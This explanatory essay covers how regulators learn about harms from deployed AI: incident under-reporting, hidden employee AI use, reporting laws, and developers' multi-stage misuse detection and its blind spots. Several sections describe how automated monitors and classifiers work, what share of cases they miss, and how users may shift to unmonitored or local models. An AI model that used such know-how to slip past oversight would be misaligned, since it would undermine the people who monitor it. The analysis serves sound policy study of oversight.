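# How oversight of deployed AI depends on the cooperation of those it oversees

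## Who can see what a deployed AI system does

Oversight of deployed artificial intelligence (AI) means learning how AI systems behave once people rely on them, and acting on that knowledge. Governments have begun to give this work to regulators, but the companies and people being overseen hold most of the facts a regulator needs. Testing before release does not remove the problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that real use produces failures that earlier tests did not anticipate, because people attack systems, put them to unplanned uses, or encounter behaviour that emerges only in operation. Collecting information on how a system behaves and is used after its release is called post-deployment monitoring.

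A *developer* (called a "provider" in EU law) builds an AI model and usually runs it for others. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work or products. A *user* gives the system tasks, either as a customer or as a deployer's employee. Any of them is an *overseen party* if a regulator is responsible for monitoring its conduct. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm. Laws require reports of only some kinds of incidents, and those kinds differ between laws. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

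### What each party sees

In a hypothetical case, an American hospital buys an AI tool that reads patients' charts and recommends drug doses. One evening the tool recommends a full dose of a blood thinner for a patient who needs much less because their kidneys are failing. The clinician on duty accepts the recommendation. Two days later, on another ward, the patient has a serious internal bleed but survives.

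The clinician saw the recommendation and the patient, and knows how much thought went into accepting it. But patients on blood thinners sometimes bleed even when the recommendation was good, so a clinician can't easily tell from one case whether the cause was a bad recommendation or bad luck. A plainly poor tool might leave even less evidence. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, imagine physicians who find a triage tool useless and stop looking at it. They would not think of that as a malfunction to report.

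The hospital holds the chart, the outcome and, if it kept one, a log of what the tool recommended. It could pull the records of fifty kidney patients and check their doses, if somebody thought to. It cannot see what happens at other hospitals, and it may not know that the developer updated the model last week. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) address both gaps in their 2025 guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. They ask hospitals to monitor purchased tools locally and to set up channels through which they and the vendor can tell each other about updates and problems.

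If the tool runs on the developer's servers and the contract lets the developer keep the traffic, it can see chart data going in and recommendations coming out at every hospital that bought the product. It might notice that doses for kidney patients shifted after an update, but it does not see the bleed. The developer's role may also be split among several companies, since the firm that sold the tool may rent the underlying model from another firm and run it on a third firm's computers. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all the potential signs of harm.

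The patient knows about the bleed but may never learn that software proposed the dose. The hospital guidance recommends telling patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care. A patient who does find out can sue, and lawsuits sometimes reveal facts that no official report contained. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprinted Reuters investigation, describes two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery and sued over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the head. The suits allege that TruDi's AI contributed to the injuries, which the company denies. A court order kept Reuters from reading some of the records.

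The regulator, in this case the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, learns of the event only when somebody reports it, and the reports often lack basic details. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports that the FDA received about AI devices between 2010 and 2023. None gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. In 73% of them, the report did not say whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

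### Records, duties and volunteered reports

The FDA can learn about the bleed because a machine recorded it, because the law requires someone to report it, or because someone chooses to report it.

Automatic records include logs of inputs, outputs, times and model versions. They are written without anyone having to decide to do so, so they depend less on goodwill at the moment of the event than any other source, though people still control how long they are kept and who may read them. They also miss a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. A log of the hospital's dosing tool would show the dose but not the bleed, unless someone linked it to the patient's chart.

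The law sets the route that compelled reports take. If the dosing tool counts as a medical device, then under the rules in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* the hospital must report the serious injury to the manufacturer within ten working days of learning of it. Apart from an annual summary, the hospital reports directly to the FDA only if it does not know who the manufacturer is. The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA, or five working days if the danger calls for urgent remedial action. So the FDA would first hear of this bleed from the company whose product is under suspicion. If the patient had died, the hospital would have had to tell the FDA as well. If a pharmacist had caught the dose in time, the hospital would not have had to report it to anyone, although the manufacturer would have to report a malfunction it heard of if that malfunction could well injure someone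 the next time.

All other reporting is voluntary. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinicians and patients may report to the FDA but need not. The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to volunteer "blinded" reports of AI safety events, which hide the hospital's identity, to an independent organisation that shares the lessons with others. They prefer this to a new reporting duty because they fear that regulatory burden would stifle innovation. Hospitals may learn a lot from such a scheme while regulators learn rather little, because the reports need not go to a regulator.

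### Why a duty to report still needs cooperation

Even when the law requires incident reports, a regulator depends on the overseen party to notice an incident, decide that it is reportable, and admit it to an outsider. A regulator with no other source of information cannot tell a hospital that had no incidents from one that had some but did not report them.

The losses are unusually well measured in American hospitals, though for patient harm in general rather than harm from AI. The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) had clinicians read the medical records of 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and they found 299 harm events. The office then asked the hospitals what they had done about each one and received answers for 266. It published the results in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and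 States* (2025; CMS is the agency that runs Medicare) and a companion report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

The largest loss came from failures to notice harm. Hospitals had definitely recorded only 94 of the 266 events in their own incident or surveillance systems. They had missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had recorded the rest. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and severe events were no more likely to be recorded than temporary ones.

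Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded events, and hospitals reported five of them. Compliance was lowest under state rules, with one of eight events reported. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. The gap remained even though Medicare can cut payments to hospitals that do not routinely report certain infections. Fifteen events are too few to give a precise rate. One hospital had not reported an infection because its staff believed the patient arrived with it, but the reviewing physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. HHS OIG attributes much of the under-reporting to confusion about the criteria. The study did not try to determine whether that confusion was sincere or a convenient excuse, which an outsider can hardly do.

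AI makes it harder to classify an event as a malfunction. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Nobody can call that a malfunction, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. If the device gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is clearly miscalibrated, but no single case shows this, and the FDA's system collects single cases. Reports can also include errors that the software didn't make. One company reported a patient injury after its heart analysis missed a problem, and later traced the error to a human analyst.

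### Self-reports and tips

Who is reporting on whom also matters. A *self-report* is a report by an overseen party about its own failure or violation, such as the developer telling the FDA that its update broke the dosing of blood thinners. A *tip* is a report by one person or organisation about the conduct of another, such as a nurse telling the FDA that the hospital has been ignoring bad doses for months. The patient's complaint is also a tip. The hospital's compelled report to the manufacturer is partly both, because it concerns someone else's product and a dose that the hospital's own clinician approved.

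People send tips and self-reports for different reasons. A self-reporter must weigh the risk of a penalty, a lawsuit or bad press against the chance that the matter will come out anyway and any leniency on offer. A tipster, such as a nurse, does not face the penalty, but may worry about losing a job, doubt that anyone will act, or be angry enough not to care. A promise of lighter fines could therefore bring in more self-reports without affecting the nurse's decision, while protection against dismissal might encourage tips but not self-reports. Much of the evidence on cooperation with authorities concerns only one of the two. Civilians who inform police about a crime are giving tips, so a finding about them does not necessarily apply to a factory that discloses its own illegal discharge, which is a self-report.

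### Visibility and trust

*Visibility* is the share of relevant events that the regulator learns of in time and in enough detail to act. The inspector general's figures allow a rough estimate. Besides the five reports they were compelled to make, hospitals voluntarily reported seven of the 79 recorded events that they had no duty to report. So 12 of the 266 events, or 4.5%, were reported to any outside body, and some of the seven voluntary reports went to accreditation or professional bodies instead of a regulator. The estimate is probably a little low, because it leaves out confidential reports to patient safety organisations and treats "don't know" as "no". It also depends on which events count as relevant, since most of the recorded events carried no duty to report.

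*Trust in the regulator* is the overseen party's belief that the regulator will use reports as promised and not against whoever made them. Trust most directly affects the last step, admission. A hospital that fully trusts the FDA still cannot report a bleed that nobody connected with the software. In the inspector general's sample, most events were lost before anyone had to decide whether to tell an outsider, which limits how many trust alone could have recovered. But distrust can also cause earlier losses, because staff who expect trouble may avoid writing things down or may read the definition of harm narrowly. These losses then look like failures to notice.

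### Why public incident counts do not measure visibility

Two public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from news reports. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) in the OECD monitor. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 new incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and the OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, a summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

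It is natural to read these figures as a rise in harm, or else as a sign that the world now sees more of the harm there is. They cannot establish either. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes three quantities, which one can write as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone records

The last factor is the one that resembles visibility, and the count alone does not reveal it. Suppose that the AI Incident Database caught one incident in ten in 2024 and one in twenty in 2025. Its entries would then stand for 2,330 incidents in the first year and 7,240 in the second, so harm tripled while the recorded share halved. With the two rates swapped, the same entries would mean that incidents fell from 4,660 to 3,620. (These rates are invented. Nobody knows the real ones.)

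Mengesha and colleagues took as a real example conversations in which Americans turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They searched the OECD monitor for cases in which a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They then used figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT to estimate the true scale, at roughly 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so on these estimates the total harm grew while the share of conversations that went wrong fell from about 60% to a third. The estimates are rough because the researchers assumed that other chatbots and their users behave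 like ChatGPT and its users, but they draw on usage data that the databases lack and that OpenAI chose to publish.

The FDA's reports have the same weakness. The agency received eight reports about the TruDi system before the manufacturer added AI and has received at least 100 since, according to Tuoi Tre News. Without the number of operations in each period, the increase is only a reason to investigate, especially since publicity and lawsuits may have prompted people to report. Babic and colleagues found that fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of the reports on AI devices, and they suggest that those products' manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting.

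Public databases of AI incidents record what journalists and volunteers have found. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI requires regulators to publish the incident reports that companies send them. A regulator may therefore hold reports on incidents that appear in no public database, and may learn of others only from the newspapers.

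## What companies can see of how their AI is used

The first source of information about a deployed AI system is the person using it. If that person is at work, their employer is usually the first organisation that could learn of a problem, but many employees do not tell their employer that they use AI.

### Employees who hide their AI use

Deloitte asked 25,000 workers in the United Kingdom about AI, and 63% said they had used it at work. Almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. Microsoft asked a slightly different question and found that 71% of British employees had used AI tools that their employer had not approved. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security,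 cited Microsoft's figure in September 2026 in a warning about "shadow AI", AI that staff use outside approved systems. Security teams "should not assume they are seeing the full picture", an NCSC official says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

Both figures could be right. An employer that has never thought about chatbots has neither approved nor banned them, so its staff could count towards Microsoft's figure but not Deloitte's. Such employers seem common. Researchers in Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and only 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* also reports that 57% of employees hide their use of AI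 and present AI-generated work as their own.

That survey is nearly two years old, and Americans at least may have become more open since. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey of 2,037 working adults for WalkMe, a company that sells AI software to businesses. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. WalkMe thinks workers have become more comfortable with AI.

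All these surveys rely on people admitting that they use AI, and someone who hides it from a manager may also hide it from a pollster. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) tried to measure this by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and then about their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*. Every student's peers come from the same student body, so the two figures should roughly agree if everyone answers accurately. When the researchers asked other students to explain the gap, most cited shame and fear of looking incompetent. Students might also overestimate how much their peers use AI, so the 30-point gap may not all be concealment.

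The host of Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* suggests that workers, by contrast, may exaggerate their AI use if their employer wants them to use it, and Imas agrees that the setting matters.

Companies can track data instead of asking employees how they use AI. Cyberhaven, a security firm that tracks how data moves in hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts and that almost 40% of AI interactions involved sensitive data, Claims Journal reports. Cyberhaven sells protection against this kind of use, but its figures do not depend on employees admitting to it.

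### What it costs to admit using AI

People who don't disclose that they use AI may be right to expect that disclosure would make others trust them less. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, professors of management and marketing, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found each time that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20% less. The University of Arizona's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* adds that trust fell even when people said that they had only used AI for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves.

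Staying silent about AI use is also risky, because trust fell furthest when a third party exposed it. But disclosure is certain to lower trust, while silence lowers it only if the person gets caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure lowers trust by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 30. Silence then preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two in three, and for a chatbot on a private phone the chance is probably much lower.

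The experiments measured how an audience reacts, so they show why people might conceal their AI use but not how many do. The motive might also weaken. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable.

Unlike employees, freelancers answer to clients instead of a boss. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) grouped freelancers by how they handle disclosure of AI use. The largest group, 16 people (39%), mentioned AI only if the client asked, and another three (7%) would not disclose it at all. Many of them saw nothing dishonest in staying silent, because AI was so widespread that bringing it up felt unnecessary or awkward. They also believed that a client who objected could end the contract or demand a refund.

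Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, expect that rules requiring everyone to disclose all AI use would produce compliant statements while the concealment continued. They analysed 1,250 short interviews about AI at work, which the AI developer Anthropic had collected using an AI interviewer, and used a language model to label what people hid and what they took care not to hide. Workers readily hid how little effort a piece of work had taken. Where that subject came up, 82.4% of cases involved creating or allowing a false impression, and 5.5% involved resisting it. Workers were more careful about being able to vouch for the content. Among scientists, cases of protecting that ability outnumbered cases of letting it weaken by nine to one.

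The interviews did not test a disclosure rule, so the claim that one would fail is a prediction. Still, the pattern in the interviews suggests that employers would do better to ask what part people played in the work. Van Nuenen and colleagues want organisations to specify which kinds of human involvement must stay open to inspection, and who may inspect them. A hospital that followed this advice would care more about whether a clinician had checked the dose than about whether the clinician had used AI.

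### What an employer cannot pass on

Suppose the clinician in the earlier hospital case had typed the patient's details into a chatbot on a personal phone instead of using the hospital's dosing tool. The chart would show the dose and the clinician's name, but not the chatbot. If the patient bled, the hospital would probably investigate it as an ordinary prescribing error, and it could truthfully tell the FDA that it knew of no AI incident. The chatbot's developer might still have the conversation, but it would not know that a real patient had received the dose.

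The hospital in this example never learns that AI was involved, so even enormous fines would not lead it to file a report, though nobody lies to a regulator.

Employers can investigate, but Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer quoted by Claims Journal, says they often lack evidence when staff use their own ChatGPT accounts on their phones. Murray adds that it can be unclear whether someone is doing a work task or only improving their general knowledge.

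Gloucestershire Police, an English force, dismissed a member of staff for using AI against its rules. A dismissal like that may well discourage unapproved use, but it also gives anyone who has already made a mistake with an unapproved tool a strong reason not to mention it, and regulators need to hear about such mistakes. The NCSC advises employers to reduce shadow AI without expecting to eliminate it, and to make staff feel able to talk about the tools they want. This seems sensible, although the agency gives no figures for how much more staff would admit. Many employers have not reached even this stage, as half of the AI users in Deloitte's survey had received no formal guidance or training.

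### How developers search for misuse

The developer of a chatbot can see conversations that pass through its own servers without an employee having to disclose them. Developers search these conversations for users who break their rules or the law, a practice called *misuse detection*. There are too many conversations for people to read them all, so developers narrow the search in stages.

Monitoring starts with fast automated filters that, according to Sidhu and colleagues, check what users type and what the model answers during the conversation. Some look for exact matches. To find images of child sexual abuse, for example, Anthropic compares the digital fingerprints of uploaded files with those of known images. It also uses classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise a category of content. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company reported 5,005 pieces of content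 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material, in the second half of 2025.

Most misuse has no known signature to match, so filters have to infer it from the words. Fast filters therefore flag suspicious conversations for slower classifiers that use more computation. A calculation with invented rates shows why one stage is not enough. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100 million conversations involve someone planning violence. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 900 real cases and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are real. If a slower classifier then keeps 95% of the real cases and removes 99% of the false ones, reviewers receive 855 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, which is a manageable workload. But the two stages together miss 145 real cases, and the developer doesn't know which conversations they are.

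Developers also analyse stored records in bulk to find problems that no single conversation reveals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built for this. One of Anthropic's Claude models summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and the system drops groups too small to protect the privacy of the people in them. In a test on roughly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic has used it to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, where no single conversation broke the rules but the pattern across accounts did. It has also used Clio to find where its ordinary classifiers flagged harmless conversations or missed harmful ones. Because the system drops small groups, it is unlikely to reveal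 one person planning something unusual.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says that human investigators then review what an actor was doing and how, and try to identify who is behind it if the evidence allows. Their leads come from detection tools and the company's enforcement team, but also from partners and public sources, so even a company with direct access to the conversations relies partly on information from outside.

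If the investigators confirm misuse, Anthropic bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its classifiers. Banned users can appeal. In the second half of 2025 they filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3% of the number of appeals. These figures don't measure how many bans were correct, because Anthropic judges its own decisions, some wrongly banned users never appeal, and some people who deserved a ban probably appeal anyway.

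In the last stage, Anthropic shares findings with governments and other companies when it considers them relevant, and it publishes some cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance, influence operations and biological misuse. The company says these are the most notable and novel cases it has found and are not typical misuse. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only a subset of the bans in that period, chosen because they had enough detail for a thorough assessment.

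These reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, but poor evidence of how common misuse is. A regulator reading them sees only the cases that the developer found, judged important and was willing to publish, and the developer cannot count the cases its filters missed.

### When a developer tells the police

Until 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set a high threshold for referring users' conversations to the police. In its August 2025 statement *Helping people when they need it most*, the company said that reviewers might refer a case if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

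In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Employees had discussed whether to alert the police, but the company decided against it because it did not see a credible and imminent plan.

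The early stages of misuse detection worked in this case. The software flagged the account, people reviewed it and the company closed it. OpenAI then decided not to tell anyone outside the company, though it was free to do so. The ban also didn't end the attacker's access. OpenAI found a second account after the police had named the attacker.

OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referring cases. Reviewers could now refer a case even if the user had not revealed a target, a method and a time. The company said it would have referred the June 2025 account under the new rules, and it promised a direct line of contact with Canadian police.

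It is hard to tell from one case whether the new threshold is better. The reviewers in June 2025 did not know what that account's user would do, and had to compare the account with all the others that contained violent talk but led to no violence. With a lower threshold, the company will refer more real threats to the police, but also more novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress. To judge whether the change is an improvement, an outsider would need to know how many users the company refers and what the police find when they follow up.

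### Where a developer's view ends

All of this works only on conversations the developer can see. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer does not keep their data. Automated filters can still act while such a request is being processed, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a week later cannot read the conversation. Other customers run a model on their own machines, and the developer may then receive no data. The same is true of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Once someone has a copy, the developer cannot stop them from using it by banning an account.

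People may choose these arrangements for good reasons. A hospital that refuses to let an AI developer store its patients' charts is protecting the patients. But it also takes on monitoring that the developer would otherwise have shared, because the hospital's own logs may be the only record of what the model recommended.

Even a complete record of a conversation does not show what happened next, such as whether the user sent a persuasive letter to a grandmother's bank. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse its models typically combine them with websites and social media accounts, and that some use different AI models at different points in an operation. Each developer then sees only part of the operation, and that part may look harmless.

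Some harms, like the errors of a miscalibrated medical device, also can't be detected from any single record. A hiring tool that slightly disadvantages older applicants produces thousands of rejections that each look ordinary. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers and deployers may both be unable to detect incidents whose effects are this spread out, so finding them depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Collecting these reports directly from the public is one way to find harms that companies may miss.

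### Failures that the monitors missed

Developers and cloud companies also use automatic monitors to detect malfunctions, and one study has measured how often these monitors miss them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the analysis of cloud incidents that Sidhu and colleagues cite, examines Microsoft's internal records of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, through which customers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. The records run from June 2020 to February 2024 and include hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI. Customers and Microsoft's own engineers reported 38.3% of these incidents. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7% of incidents and monitors caught the rest.

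These are service failures, not misuse. In a sample of severe incidents sorted by main symptom, 49.8% involved degraded performance, such as slow or failing requests, and 35.7% involved a failure to deploy a model or other resources. In the remaining 14.5%, the service ran normally but its output was bad. The word "incident" is also much broader here than in the rest of this discussion, because an incident need not have harmed anyone.

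Chen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to immaturity. Almost half of the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service, and the monitors were less varied overall, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in other services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents they raised, against 3.8% elsewhere. If Chen and colleagues are right, the gap should shrink as the tools improve, and it may already have done so, since the data stop in early 2024.

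Part of the problem may be harder to fix. A conventional monitor checks whether a request failed or took too long. When a model returns fluent nonsense, the request counts as a success, and every measurement of the server's health looks normal. Users often had to report these cases. The dosing tool in the hospital example would fail this way, by returning a well-formed answer with the wrong number in it.

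The study also bears on misuse detection, because content filters were at fault in 3.8% of the severe incidents. They either let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests. A filter that stops working unnoticed produces fewer flags, and anyone counting flags could mistake the drop for better behaviour by users.

The 38.3% figure is the share of recorded incidents that a person noticed first. Failures that neither a person nor a monitor noticed are missing from the data, so the share that monitors miss could be higher. The figures also come from a single company. Still, they show that at one of the best-equipped firms in the industry, a large part of what engineers knew about their AI services came from people who chose to report problems.

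Engineers also took longer to resolve incidents reported by people than those raised by a monitor, partly because a monitor's alert often includes diagnostic data and a link to instructions, while a customer's complaint that the answers have become strange includes neither.

### Whether users hold back when they know someone is watching

Monitoring can change the behavior it measures. A user who learns that reviewers may read a conversation, and may pass it to the police, could stop asking certain questions or take them to a model that nobody monitors. The developer would then see less misuse and might conclude that misuse had fallen, even if it had only moved elsewhere.

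OpenAI's looser referral rules would be a natural test, but ChatGPT's total number of users would not be enough to show their effect. Use of AI has been growing for many other reasons, and someone who stops confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot may still use it for recipes. It would be more useful to compare how often people discuss sensitive and ordinary topics before and after the change, and OpenAI has the data to do this.

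The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the American government was collecting internet data on a vast scale. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects between January 2012 and August 2014. Visits had been rising before the leaks. They then fell abruptly, by between 20% and 30% depending on the comparison, and continued to fall afterwards. Reading an encyclopedia article about al-Qaeda is legal, so most of the readers who stayed away presumably had nothing to hide.

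A before-and-after study can't easily separate the effect of one event from other changes around the same time. Interest in terrorism follows the news, and two brothers had bombed the Boston Marathon two months before the leaks, so some of the later fall in views of terrorism articles could be curiosity returning to normal. Penney did not find the same drop in articles on less sensitive subjects, which makes a general decline in Wikipedia reading an unlikely explanation. This comparison does less to rule out the Boston explanation, because a bombing would raise interest in terrorism without affecting the other articles.

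Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied a broader set of topics, using 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. After the leaks, Google searches fell for the terms rated as risky. Outside the United States, they also fell for embarrassing or personal terms, which is hard to attribute to the news about terrorism. The effect was much smaller than the one Penney found. The researchers saw only Google's figures, so they could not distinguish people who gave up a search from people who switched to another search engine.

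That distinction matters a great deal to an AI regulator. If users hold back, some lose help they were entitled to, but misuse may also fall. If they switch to a model on their own computer, the misuse continues where no developer can see it. Neither study shows which is more likely with chatbots. Both concern government surveillance, whereas a company monitors chatbot use and calls the police only in some cases. People also tell chatbots things they would never type into a search box, which could make them more sensitive to being watched or could mean they have stopped thinking about it.

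The average effect could also be small even if the effect is large among the people who matter most to the police. The Snowden studies mostly covered ordinary readers, who lose little by skipping an article. Someone planning an attack has far more to lose from being noticed, and someone in a crisis may not think about surveillance at all. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge opened another account with the company that had closed the first.

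## How incident reports reach a regulator

Most companies that discover an AI incident have no duty to report it to a regulator. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide fall outside any incident reporting framework. By July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reports mandatory for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

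The United States has no federal equivalent, though older laws cover some cases. Every state requires companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain personal data, for example. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked, no consumer suffered and no investor would care, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

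### What the laws require

One of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, set out in Article 55, applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk" in the Act's terms. They must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, according to the wording quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and sometimes to national authorities. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

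Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and any other serious incident within 15 days. An employer that uses the software must tell the provider immediately if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting*. As with American medical devices, the regulator will often hear of a problem from the company that made the product.

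Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Three weeks after that date, it sent providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Article 73 was also due to start on 2 August 2026, but earlier that year the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, the postponement in practice delays this reporting duty.

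SB 53 covers far fewer companies. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours.

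New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports under the act will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 also allows 72 hours, and both laws use essentially California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

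| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Providers that signed it | AI Office | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Voluntary, in use |
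| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority where the incident happened | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No practical effect before December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Starts 1 January 2027 |
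| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |

The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* gives the maximum fine under the AI Act as 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

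### From an event to a report

Before a regulator receives a report, someone at the company has to notice the event, connect it to an AI system, judge it serious enough to report, get the lawyers' approval and send it. The company has some discretion at every step, and the losses compound. If 80% of the events that ought to be reported made it through each step (an invented rate), only about a third would reach the regulator.

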